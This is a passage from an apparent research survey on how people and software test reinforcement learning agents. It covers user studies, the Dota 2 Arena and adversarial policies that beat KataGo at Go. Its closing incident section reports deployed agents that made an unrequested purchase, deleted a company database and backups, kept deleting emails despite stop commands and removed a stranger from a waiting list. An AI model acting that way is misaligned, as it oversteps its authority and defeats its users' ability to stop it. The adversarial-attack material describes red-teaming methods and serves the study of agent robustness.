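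Even a well-chosen query can only find failures that were recorded. A sample of 1,000 random episodes from the motorway agent that crashes once in 10,000 episodes will probably contain no crash. An empty result may therefore mean either that the agent avoids the situation or that there are too few recordings.

The search program would work on any recordings, so a team could add episodes from a fuzzer or another test generator, including those that passed the programmed oracle. Amitai and colleagues did not try this.

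Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, offer another way to record unfamiliar situations. They run the agent normally, pause it at a random moment and hand control for a fixed number of steps to an exploration policy, which steers towards situations the agent rarely meets. The agent then takes over again, and the user watches what it does. In the motorway task, the exploration policy might drive into a gap between two lorries and then return control.

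The software could instead place the car between the lorries directly, but that might create impossible situations, such as two overlapping vehicles. Driving the car there ensures that the situation is reachable. This also means that the method cannot show how the agent would behave in places it cannot reach in the simulator, or on a road where ice changes how the car responds everywhere.

Frost and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world with four connected rooms. The agent had learned to reach its goal from one room but usually failed from another. Participants were recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and probably had little experience of reinforcement learning. They watched ten clips, then tried to predict how the agent would behave when it started in an unfamiliar room. One group saw random clips from the agent's usual starting room, another saw clips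 of moments when the agent was most certain of its action, and the third saw clips from the new method.

| | Random clips | Clips of high certainty | Clips after exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the agent's real behaviour from three videos | 4% | 15% | 36% |
| Predicted whether it would succeed | 63% | 64% | 69% |

The new method did significantly better than the others on the first task, but guessing would have been right 33% of the time. The differences on the second task were not statistically significant. Each group had only ten people for the first task and between 17 and 21 for the second.

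The scores of 4% and 15% are far below chance, so the ordinary clips seem to have misled people. One of the wrong videos always showed an agent that succeeded. The researchers noticed that many participants assumed an agent that did well in one situation would do well everywhere, which may explain their wrong choices. A user who watches only typical episodes of a motorway agent could develop the same false confidence in it.

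Predicting behaviour is also harder than noticing a failure. In the clips after exploration, the agent entered rooms from which it usually failed, so some clips presumably showed it failing. Reporting those clips would have been enough for testing, even if the tester could not predict the next failure. The researchers did not ask for such reports, so the study may understate how useful the method is for testing. However, they programmed the exploration policy by hand, which is much easier for four rooms than for motorway traffic.

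### Clips that contrast two agents

An automated search can also look for situations where two agents behave differently, and people can then judge which did better. Amitai and Amir (2021) point out in *I Don't Think So* that summarising each agent separately is poorly suited to this comparison. The same moments may count as important for two good agents, and the agents may act alike in them, so their HIGHLIGHTS clips can look similar even if the agents differ elsewhere.

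Their method, called DISAGREEMENTS, lets one agent drive and asks the other at every step what it would do. When the answers differ, the software lets each agent continue separately for a few steps. It then compares where they end up:

importance = | value of the first agent's final state − value of the second agent's final state |

The value of each state is the sum of both agents' estimates, which are rescaled so that neither agent's numbers dominate. If the agents value the first outcome at 0.9 and 0.8 and the second at 0.3 and 0.2, the importance is 1.7 − 0.5 = 1.2, and the clip is a good candidate for the summary. If one agent overtakes on the left and the other on the right but they reach similar positions, the importance is close to zero.

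The software shows both agents on screen together. In user studies, people identified the better agent more often with these clips than with HIGHLIGHTS. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) collects disagreements in the same way to explain how two agents' preferences differ.

DISAGREEMENTS works only for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. If agents can set any steering angle, two of them will almost never choose the same one, so almost every frame will count as a disagreement. The method also finds only disagreements that arise in ordinary episodes. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) addresses both problems by searching for surroundings that make the agents behave differently.

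The robots have to cross a crowd of ten simulated people without touching anyone. The software runs two robots in identical surroundings, which the search changes step by step. The search earns a reward for the difference between the robots' actions, calculated by squaring the difference in each component and adding the results. If one robot moves at (1, 0) and the other at (0, 1), the reward is 1 + 1 = 2. The search also earns a reward for the difference between the robots' final states. Without this second reward, it might favour robots that swerve in opposite directions at every step but stay close together, which would look much the same to a viewer.

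Du and colleagues asked 40 people on Mechanical Turk to judge three versions of one robot, each saved at a different stage of training.

| | Random clips | Clips from the search | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the better of two robots | 65 of 120 (54%) | 114 of 120 (95%) | 50% |
| Ranked all three correctly | 12 of 40 (30%) | 26 of 40 (65%) | 17% |

This is the strongest evidence here that automated search can help people without specialist training to judge agents. People did little better than guessing when they judged a pair from random clips, but were nearly always right with clips found by the search. However, each method supplied only six clips, so the 120 judgements are not 120 independent tests of the method. A different set of random clips might have been more or less informative.

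The participants also compared robots rather than looking for faults. If both versions of a robot pass too close to pedestrians in the same way, the search won't find a contrast between them. A large contrast may not involve a failure either, since two robots could take different but safe routes.

Du and colleagues adapted their search from adaptive stress testing, which learns how to make an agent fail by changing its surroundings. An existing version for two agents looks for situations where one fails and the other does not. Clips from that search would suit a human tester better, because each would show a failure and evidence that another agent could avoid it.

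## Judging decisions and locating faults

A clip of the motorway agent hitting a lorry shows that the agent failed but not why, and the mistake may have come several seconds earlier. To locate the fault, a tester has to work out which decision was wrong and what led to it.

### After-Action Review for AI

The US Army devised the after-action review so that soldiers could go over a training exercise with a facilitator, and people in medicine and emergency response have also used it. After-Action Review for AI, or AAR/AI, applies the same routine to an agent's decisions. It has seven steps:

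1. The facilitator explains the domain, such as the rules of a game.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The facilitator goes over what was supposed to happen at one decision.
4. An assessor describes what did happen.
5. The assessor suggests why it happened.
6. The assessor notes what they have learned from this decision.
7. After the last decision, the assessor draws lessons from all of them together.

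The group repeats steps 3 to 6 for each decision. Suppose the motorway agent pulls out in front of a fast car. Under AAR/AI, a user would have to say that the agent should overtake without forcing anyone to brake, that it pulled out with a car 15 metres behind, and that it may be responding only to cars ahead. The user can then test that explanation against the next lane change.

The answer in step 5 is a guess, and people can easily read too much into behaviour. In *Can you see how I learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed 43 people videos of two agents at the beginning, middle and end of training. The observers described the agents as having goals and knowledge, and sometimes as reasoning, although one agent only learned a table of values for its actions.

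### Ten bugs in a strategy game

Khanna and colleagues tested AAR/AI with 65 people who knew strategy games but had no training in AI. They randomly assigned 33 to use the procedure and 32 to work without it. Everyone watched the same game of Tug of War, which the agent lost. The replay paused before each of two decisions so that participants could predict what the agent would buy. Participants then saw its choice and a diagram of the future states it had predicted, and clicked on anything that looked wrong.

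Both groups described what the agent had done. The AAR/AI group also had to explain why and say what they would change. They answered similar questions about every problem they marked, and they could label the problems. They had to finish one row of the diagram before starting another, while the other group could move around the diagram freely.

The diagram contained ten known bugs, five for each decision. In one, the agent had four buildings that produce marines in the top lane but predicted 21 marines there. In another, it predicted that it would win even though its own base had no health left. A participant earned up to one point for marking a bug's location and one for describing it, which gives

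recall = points earned / 20

precision = points earned / (2 × number of reports)

Reporting the same bug again earned no extra points. Someone who made eight reports and fully identified two bugs would earn 4 points, giving a recall of 20% and a precision of 25%.

| | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Average number of reports | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Average recall | 23.3% | 8.0% |
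| Average precision | 17.9% | 11.6% |

The AAR/AI group did better on every bug. They also made twice as many reports, which could have raised their recall even if they were marking carelessly, but their precision was higher too. The evidence for the gain in recall is very strong (p < 0.0001), while the gain in precision was barely significant (p = 0.046).

AAR/AI participants had almost six times the odds of finding any particular bug (odds ratio 5.889). Khanna's team describes them as almost six times as likely to find it, but odds are the chance of finding a bug divided by the chance of missing it. If 40% of one group and 10% of another find a bug, the odds are 0.4/0.6 and 0.1/0.9. These differ by a factor of six, although the first group is only four times as likely to find the bug. The AAR/AI group's average recall was about three times as high as the other participants'.

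It is unclear which part of the procedure helped, because the groups differed in their questions, order of work and labels. The AAR/AI group also spent significantly longer on both decisions, which may explain some of the gain. Participants whose labels referred to the game, to counting or to the agent's predictions tended to score higher. One of them, who chose the label "number", noticed that the map contained only six marines when there should have been nine. Finding that error takes arithmetic and a little knowledge of the game. However, careful people may both write better labels and find more bugs, so the labels may not have caused the higher scores.

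Both groups consisted of people, so the experiment measures the value of a procedure and doesn't compare people with software. The researchers did use software beforehand to collect the bugs. They wrote scripts that searched for objectively wrong predictions, such as those that broke the rules of the game, and then checked the results by hand. This method favours bugs that a script can detect, so it provides little evidence about bad decisions that only a player would recognise.

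### Choosing which decisions to judge

Khanna's participants reviewed two decisions from a game that can have up to 40. The researchers had picked those two because they contained bugs, but a user testing a new agent has no such guidance. In *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* (2014), Groce and colleagues addressed this problem for classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories. Their software selects which of a classifier's outputs the user should judge.

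Khanna and colleagues describe the approach as covering different combinations of inputs and outputs. Suppose a program has sorted 10,000 emails into folders and their owner has time to check 50. A random sample might contain 40 newsletters, nearly all in the right folder. A sample that covers more combinations would include only a few newsletters, leaving room for unusual emails and emails in rarely used folders.

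Some of this also applies to agents that take sequences of actions. Their users also have little time, and software can help by choosing what they see, as HIGHLIGHTS does with clips. The user may also be the only person who can judge the agent's decisions, as with Groce's classifiers.

However, unlike the emails in this example, an agent's decisions affect the situations it faces next. If the motorway agent moves into a slow lane, that determines which cars surround it for some time afterwards. The user may have to watch the next several decisions before they can judge the first, so 50 judgements could take much longer than checking 50 emails. They may also count one mistake several times if they judge each of its consequences separately. Once developers retrain the agent, it may get into different situations, so a sample that covered its old behaviour well may not cover its new behaviour.

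### Spotting a faulty agent from altered images

Some faults are hard to see in any single decision. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, trained two agents to play *Space Invaders*, in which a ship shoots at approaching aliens from behind barriers. They hid the ship from one agent, so its choices could not depend on the ship's position. After much longer training, this agent scored almost as well as the normal one. The fault caused few visible failures, and a test based only on the score would have missed it.

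To expose such faults, the software makes a counterfactual image, which is a game image with the smallest change that would make the agent act differently. In one example, removing a single alien makes the agent move right instead of moving left and shooting. The software starts with the numbers that represent the image inside the agent's network. It converts them to a more compact code and searches for a new code that minimises

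squared distance from the original code + log(1 − probability of the new action)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second falls as the new action becomes more likely. Raising that action's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the second term by about 1.6, so the change is worthwhile only if the squared distance grows by less than that. A separate network then redraws the image to match the new action probabilities.

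The ship sometimes moved in the images for the normal agent but never in those for the faulty agent, because its position did not affect the faulty agent's choices. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) shows the same pattern in examples from a newer method. A single image in which the ship stays still does not show that the agent is faulty, so a tester has to compare several.

Olson and colleagues recruited 60 people who were not experts in machine learning, about half of them undergraduates and the rest from the local community. Each participant played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and said which one they thought was malfunctioning. They then studied ten explanations for each agent and answered again. Half of the participants saw counterfactual images, and the others saw real frames. The software chose these frames by searching 25 million for the closest match in which the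 agent acted differently.

| | Counterfactual images: before | Counterfactual images: after | Real frames: before | Real frames: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the faulty agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Chose the normal agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Could not tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The share of correct answers rose from 57% to 90% with counterfactual images and fell from 63% to 47% with real frames, although the drop could be due to chance. Even the closest real frame often differed from the original in several ways. In one of the faulty agent's frames, the ship had moved, which hid the fault participants were looking for.

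The researchers also asked participants whether the faulty agent was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. None of the 30 people in that group gave the right answer, the ship, before seeing the counterfactual images, although random guessing would have produced seven or eight correct answers. They may have found it implausible that an agent could play well without seeing its own ship. After they saw the images, 60% chose the ship.

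This is good evidence that people without AI training can locate a hidden fault when they have suitable help. That help included a summary chart of how often each participant had said each agent paid attention to each object. Several people said the chart influenced them most. A program could also have looked for this fault by moving each object in turn and recording whether the agent's action changed, but the study did not include such a test.

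Choosing between two agents is also fairly simple. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) consider someone who has to choose among several, such as a car buyer whose favourite self-driving car is too expensive. They asked people to rank agents, including "mutants" they had made by altering an existing agent. Dodge's dissertation, *Explanations and Processes to Enable Humans to Assess AI* (2022), presents mutation as a way to introduce variation that researchers can control. Software engineers use the same idea, called mutation testing, to evaluate how good their tests are.

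Ranking several agents is a harder test than choosing between two. Someone who guesses will pick the better of two agents half the time, but will rank four correctly only once in 24 attempts. A ranking also shows whether an explanation helps people see small differences between agents or only large ones. However, a user can rank an agent last without knowing what is wrong with it.

### Repairing a Super Mario bot

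In the *Super Mario Bros.* study, *Interactive Explanations*, participants had to diagnose and repair a bot. Of the 13 participants, eight had a background in computer science, three in design and two in the humanities. All had played the game before, so they knew the task well, and most were probably comfortable with software.

The bot had learned on the game's original first level. The test level contained situations new to the bot, which caused three failures. It ran into enemies when there were coins above it. It died when it tried to jump on an enemy and hit a platform overhead. It jumped in circles forever when it faced an enemy trapped between a pipe and a platform.

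Participants paused the game near the mistake and scrolled back to find the frame where it began, which most of them described as very important. They could then ask why the bot had chosen its action or why it hadn't chosen another, for example why it ran right instead of jumping over an enemy. The system's explanation was that jumping would bring no progress and a worse result in the long run, and it included a change in the surroundings that would have made the bot jump.

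To repair the bot, the participant used menus to select the relevant features of the situation, a better action and a goal, such as jumping right to kill an enemy. The software built a small training area with those features and had the bot practise there, starting with the suggested action. Once the bot had reached the goal three times, the software applied the learned behaviour to every situation that matched the description. This took 5 to 30 seconds.

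Twelve of the 13 participants got the bot to finish the level, and fixing the three failures took 25 minutes on average. The researchers also tried the conventional method of changing the reward and retraining. They made eight new bots, each taking three to seven hours. Two still had all three failures, and the other six had only the one with the coins. These results suggest users can repair an agent quickly if the software generalises their corrections, but the researchers designed the retraining comparison themselves and tried only eight versions.

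A successful repair also doesn't prove that the user understood the fault. Someone who tells the bot to jump at a certain spot may get it past an enemy without knowing whether the reward or the bot's predictions caused the problem. The researchers suspected wrong predictions in the coin failure and a poor reward in the other two failures, but said they still needed a better way to identify causes. Participants fixed some problems the researchers had not asked about, which suggests they could find failures themselves, although nobody counted how many.

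Five of the 13 participants could not make every change they wanted. The menus covered only what the bot could observe, such as a three-by-three grid of nearby terrain and the distance to the closest enemy. Repairs could also conflict if they applied to similar situations but served different goals. The study did not test the repaired bots on other levels.

### Judging whether an update helped

After a repair, somebody has to judge whether the agent has improved. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) studied how well 280 participants recruited online could do this. The agent moved around a small grid where it could collect coloured balls and had to avoid lava. It earned 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for each step.

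In each of five rounds, participants watched the agent and corrected actions they disagreed with. The software then replaced the agent's policy with a ready-made one that matched as many of their corrections as possible. This could do harm. For example, if a participant steered the agent away from lava, the new policy might avoid lava but also collect red balls, which the corrections did not cover.

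One group then saw the old and new policies side by side on the board where they had given feedback. Another saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. Other participants saw them on a random board or saw no comparison. Those who saw a comparison could keep or reject the update, and the researchers had told them it might make the agent worse.

When an update lowered the agent's average score over 18 boards, 42.0% of judgements were correct in the group that saw the original board, compared with 72.7% in the group that saw the largest contrast. Solomon and colleagues conclude that people often assume their feedback has helped, and that clear contrasts correct this assumption. The results support the second conclusion well, at least for this simple task.

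That assumption may not fully explain the low score of 42.0%, though. In the group that saw no comparison, updates raised the score on the feedback board in 74% of cases but raised the average over all 18 boards in only 65%. Some updates must therefore have helped on the feedback board but done harm overall. A participant who accepted one of these had correctly judged what they saw, but the replay had not shown them the boards where the update did harm.

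People also rated the replay on the original board higher than the largest contrast for helping them see how their feedback had changed the agent (5.06 versus 4.55), even though the replay led users to accept more harmful updates. A developer who relied on that rating might choose the less useful display.

The software has to calculate both policies' scores to find the board where they differ most, so it could have averaged those scores over all 18 boards and reported which policy was better without any human judgement. People add more when the score leaves out something they care about, such as how close a car drives to pedestrians. But then the board with the largest difference in score may not reveal the problem.

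### What known faults can measure

Researchers can calculate the share of faults that people find only if they know how many there are, so they plant faults or, like Khanna and colleagues, collect natural ones in advance. The percentages partly reflect how difficult the researchers made the task. In pilot tests, people rarely found some of the natural bugs in Tug of War, so Khanna's team exaggerated nine of the ten. Nobody in the group without AAR/AI found bug 6, which appears to be the only one the team left unchanged.

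Olson and colleagues had the opposite problem: their first fault was too easy to notice. When they hid half of the screen from the agent, it played only in the other half. They kept trying until they had a fault that people could not spot by watching. The 90% success rate in their study and the 23% recall in Khanna's therefore don't show that one study's participants were better at testing. Comparisons within each study are more reliable because both groups faced the same faults.

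Known faults also change how people search, because researchers tell participants that there is something to find. Khanna's team told participants that the agent would lose and asked them to find problems, and Olson's team said that one agent had malfunctioning sensors. Amitai's team told the students who looked for a planted trigger that the agent was trying to crash. A user of a finished product gets no such warning and may give up after a few uneventful episodes.

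These instructions also make it hard to measure false alarms. When one of two agents is certain to be faulty, anyone who identifies it automatically clears the other. Suppose a tester would suspect 90% of faulty agents but also 30% of sound ones. If one agent in ten is faulty, the tester would suspect 9 faulty agents and 27 sound ones out of every 100, so three-quarters of the suspicions would be wrong. Researchers could measure false alarms by including sound agents and telling participants that there might be nothing to find.

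A list of known faults can also understate testers' accuracy, because correct reports of faults not on the list count as mistakes. In the driving task of *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, seven developers each looked for ten decisions that the researchers had overridden. Using the study's explanation system, they found 61 of the 70 in total and made 33 other reports. Other practitioners reviewed those 33 and judged 27 of them to be genuine problems. The review reduced the share of all reports counted as false alarms from 35% to 6%. A similar review might have raised the low precision in Khanna's study, since the Tug of War agent that Lam and colleagues examined made thousands of impossible predictions in a single game.

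## Playing against, working with and using the agent

A person who plays against the agent can influence what it faces next, which someone watching a recording cannot do. Suppose a tester drives one of the other cars in the motorway simulator. She brakes gently in front of the agent, and it slows down. She brakes again when a lorry is beside it, and this time it swerves. She suspects that it fails to account for the neighbouring lane whenever the car ahead slows down, so she tries once more with the lorry further back. Each attempt builds on the last, as in hill climbing, but she chooses the next one by guessing why the agent behaved as it did, and she doesn't need a numerical score.

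Tests in which a person drives alongside the agent are slow and hard to repeat. The test case includes everything the tester did, so the software has to record her driving as well as the starting situation. Even an exact replay may be useless after the developers retrain the agent. If the new version brakes a second earlier, the tester's recorded car will be in the wrong place for the rest of the manoeuvre.

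### An open test in Dota 2

In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, a reinforcement learning program for the video game *Dota 2*, in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The program had just beaten the world champions. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-against-one program, and invited players to help find out whether the same was true of this one. The event, called Arena, was also a publicity exercise. It lasted four days and, according to Player.One, had 30,937 participants.

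Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reproduces OpenAI's totals for competitive games, which were 7,215 wins and 42 losses, or one loss in every 173 games. However, Packt Hub reports that the human players abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost, and an abandoned game provides little evidence about whether a strategy would eventually have worked. Without those games, the bot lost about one in 98.

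The human wins were concentrated in a few teams. One team won ten games and three others won three in a row, so these four teams account for at least 19 of the 42 wins, and at most 27 teams won any games. According to GamesBeat, people lost the first 459 games, and the teams that won at least once won 24% of their games overall.

Luck cannot explain the repeated wins. If every team had a one-in-173 chance in each game, a given team would win three in a row about once in five million attempts. The successful teams either were much better than the rest or had found a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. Joyletto's *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7,215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that the ten-win team kept to one strategy, split-pushing, in which players attack along several routes at once instead of fighting as a group. The article is a weak source, and even if it is right, the team may have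 won through skill. A win by a much weaker team using the same strategy would have been good evidence of a fault in the program.

A defeat is also a crude way to detect faults, because the program may have made serious mistakes in many of the games it won, against opponents who could not exploit them.

### A losing pattern in Go

Researchers found a way for weak players to beat a very strong program at the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. KataGo, a free Go program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo.

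The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal settings. The adversary began with random moves and learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict the replies. The adversary first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, because a beginner would lose every game against the finished program, and it moved on to stronger versions as it began to win.

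The first weakness the adversary found was close to a technicality. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules KataGo used, a player gets no points for territory that still contains enemy stones. The adversary left hopeless stones in KataGo's territory and led KataGo to pass too soon. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, choosing its moves without looking ahead. Human players would normally agree to remove such stones before counting, so a person judging these games might have awarded KataGo the win.

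Wang's team then prevented KataGo from passing while that could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. A new adversary, trained against the repaired program, found a much more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before it loses the ring.

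This adversary won 97% of games against the original KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Visits measure how much the program searches before it moves. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million visits per move, which take over an hour even on a powerful home computer.

Human amateurs beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Its success against KataGo must therefore come from a specific flaw in KataGo, not from general skill at Go. The *Dota 2* results include no such comparison.

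### What the program and the people each contributed

KataGo appeared in 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse their games. As far as Wang's team knows, none of them had ever exploited these weaknesses. This is good evidence that a serious fault can survive years of ordinary use, but weaker evidence about what people can find when they try, because most users wanted to improve their own play and had little reason to build strange rings. One of the researchers did construct a position by hand that KataGo handled badly, and this inspired the project.

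The automated search also required a lot of computing. Training the adversary that found the ring took the equivalent of 2,223 days, or about six years, on one high-end graphics processor. This was 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, and far more than the 12-hour limits that Kang and colleagues set for their test generators.

Once the pattern was known, a person could use it without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Pelrine was not an ordinary user and learned the pattern from the adversary, but other people have since used it to beat several leading Go programs.

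People also adapted the attack to other superhuman programs. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, and others have beaten ELF OpenGo with the same idea. The adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, because it still predicted their moves as if they were KataGo. The paper gives no comparable win rates for people, so the size of their advantage is unclear. Still, a person who understands why an attack works can probably adjust it to an unfamiliar opponent without the further training that a program needs.

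### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. They later added positions that online players had found, so users did contribute new test cases after the program had revealed the general pattern. The repair seemed to work, as the original adversary lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version with 4,096 visits.

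In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two others. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's network can. In every case, a newly trained adversary learned to beat the program.

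| Program attacked | Repair | Type of attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Training on ring positions | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More of the same training | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Positions from both newer attacks added | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
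| Researchers' own version of KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| New transformer program | Different type of network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs can't be ranked by these rates, because the adversaries had different amounts of training and the programs used different amounts of search. More search usually helps the defender. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, reports that the ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% with 4,096 visits to 27% with 65,536.

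The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. The ring attacks all exploit the same kind of mistake, though the rings differ in size and in what they surround. A person would find these differences slight and each version about equally easy to defend against. KataGo learned to handle the versions in its training without learning the general idea behind them.

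This matters for anyone who reuses a failure as a test, because KataGo could pass every test based on the original adversary's games and still have the underlying fault. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, but finding a new attack often took only a small fraction of that. A developer therefore has to search for new attacks again after each repair.

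In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two types of network and reduced the measured chance of a successful ring attack from 70% to 24%. But they used 24 games from the original adversary, and several other repairs had worked against that adversary before failing against a new one. KataGo's training website announced stronger versions in March and April 2026, but there appears to be no published test of whether a new adversary can beat them.

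People can carry out some of the newer attacks too. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, includes a game in which Pelrine beat the December 2023 version by hand when it used a single visit per move. With more visits, the attack requires greater precision and is hard for people to learn. A human tester may therefore be able to confirm a weakness when the agent uses few visits, but need a program to show that it persists with more.

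### Agents as partners

Winning and losing are clear outcomes, but an agent that works with people can also fail by being hard to work with. In the Arena, 35,466 games, 83% of the total, were cooperative, with agents and humans on the same team. OpenAI had assumed that cooperating with humans would require special training and was surprised at how well it worked. Its published totals count the cooperative games but do not measure how well the agents supported their partners.

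Two smaller experiments did measure this. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu and colleagues had people play Hanabi with two agents. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see each other's cards but not their own, and use a limited number of hints to build sequences of cards. One agent followed rules written by programmers. The other had learned by reinforcement learning, with a method designed to help it cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and was among the best of its kind at playing with unfamiliar programs.

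The teams' scores showed no statistically significant difference, but people clearly preferred the rule-based agent on nearly every question about the experience and generally viewed the learned agent negatively. The study could have missed a small difference in score, so it does not prove that the two agents were equally effective. It does show that people may not want an agent as their partner even if it performs well with other programs.

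In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll and colleagues examined agents' scores in their version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, for which some of them later wrote unit tests. Agents trained with copies of themselves scored very well with those copies. When paired with a program that imitated human play, they scored much worse, and worse than agents trained to work with such a program. An experiment with real people showed the same pattern, though it was less pronounced.

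An agent's score with copies of itself therefore predicted its performance with people poorly, while its score with a simulated partner based on human behaviour predicted it partly. Two copies can develop compatible habits, such as always passing on the left, and the agent can then fail with a person who passes on the right. A test generator that uses copies as partners would have trouble finding this failure because neither copy passes on the right. A better simulated partner would help, but developers need recordings of real people to build it and more games with people to check it.

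Neither experiment asked people to list the agents' faults, so a developer would still have to find out whether the Hanabi agent gave confusing hints, misread the person's hints or simply played in an unfamiliar style.

### Failures in everyday use

Once a company releases an agent, its users become testers, even if nobody planned a test. For current agents built on language models, the largest collection of such evidence in this report comes from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers selected 950 candidates from two public databases of reported AI incidents and checked each one against its sources. They kept 695 in which a deployed agent had caused harm or failed in its dealings with people, and sorted these into 12 failure modes, five of which appear below. One incident can count under several modes.

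| Failure mode | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond what the user asked | 261 | An agent told to find cheap eggs bought a dozen for about $31 |
| People cannot tell where information came from | 224 | A chatbot attributed invented articles to real journalists |
| Nobody notices an error before it has consequences | 152 | A consultancy's report to a government contained invented references |
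| The user has no time to stop a visible failure | 60 | A coding agent deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds |
| An attempt to stop the agent fails | 42 | An agent kept deleting emails despite repeated commands to stop |

These reports come from people using the systems, not from planned tests. The systems include chatbots, voice assistants, a driver-assistance system and agents that operate software. Some may not have been trained with reinforcement learning, and the researchers did not sort them by training method. The incidents are therefore useful examples of what people notice when they use an agent, but they do not measure how often reinforcement learning agents fail.

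The researchers argue that safety benchmarks, standard sets of automated tests, would miss some of these failures. Such benchmarks usually fix the user's role and judge whether the model behaved safely, but the consequences also depend on how a company has set up the agent. The agent that bought the eggs could not have done so if it had only been able to list prices. In 54 of the 60 cases where the user had no time to intervene, the agent was working largely on its own, with the user only delegating, approving or observing.

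This is a persuasive argument about what the benchmarks measure, but the researchers did not run them on the agents in these incidents, so they do not know how many failures the benchmarks would have caught. The argument is also compatible with automation. The researchers propose tests that keep the model and task the same and vary the setup, for example by adding an approval step before each purchase. Software could run many of these, but users would still help to decide whether they could have understood and stopped what the agent was doing.

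### Which failures reach the record

An incident enters the databases only if somebody notices it and reports it publicly, and the report attracts enough attention. The researchers acknowledge that severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language news are probably over-represented. Companies may fix a failure internally without publishing it, and a user who gets a slightly wrong answer may never find out. The 152 failures that went undetected at first are on record only because someone discovered them later. An academic outside the consultancy discovered the failure in its report.

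The search also missed some reported incidents. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 database entries it had not picked out, and 23 qualified. If that share held for all 2,775, the search missed about 228 incidents, roughly a quarter of those that belonged in the collection. None of the 23 required a new failure mode, which suggests that the categories cover reported incidents well, but failures that never became public may not fit them.

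There is also no count of how often people used these agents without trouble, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 695 incidents, as OpenAI could from 42 defeats in 7,257 games. A product with many reported incidents may be unreliable or just popular. Incident reports can supply ideas for test cases, but developers need planned tests to estimate a failure rate.

### Risk and consent

The Arena players chose to play against the agent and risked little more than losing a game. People affected by an agent's failure outside a game or simulator may lose much more, and may not have agreed to take part. In one of the incidents, an agent exploring a gym's booking system for its user removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place. The member had never used the agent and had no way to stop it.

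The user's agreement does not solve this problem, because a driver who accepts the risks of testing a car cannot accept them on behalf of everyone else on the road. Human supervision is not always enough either. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla's driver-assistance system was active for 37 minutes of a 41-minute journey. The driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time, despite repeated warnings. He had used the system regularly for months. The researchers cite the case as an example of how reliable operation can lead people to stop supervising.

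Developers can avoid many of these risks by having users test agents in a simulator or on copies of real data. The coding agent's nine-second deletion would have been a useful finding on a copy of the database, but a supervisor watching the real one would hardly have had time to react. When a test has to take place in the real world, the tester needs a way to stop the agent without relying on it to follow instructions. The owner of the inbox could not stop the deletion from her phone, and by the time she reached her computer and ended the program, the agent had deleted more than 200 emails.

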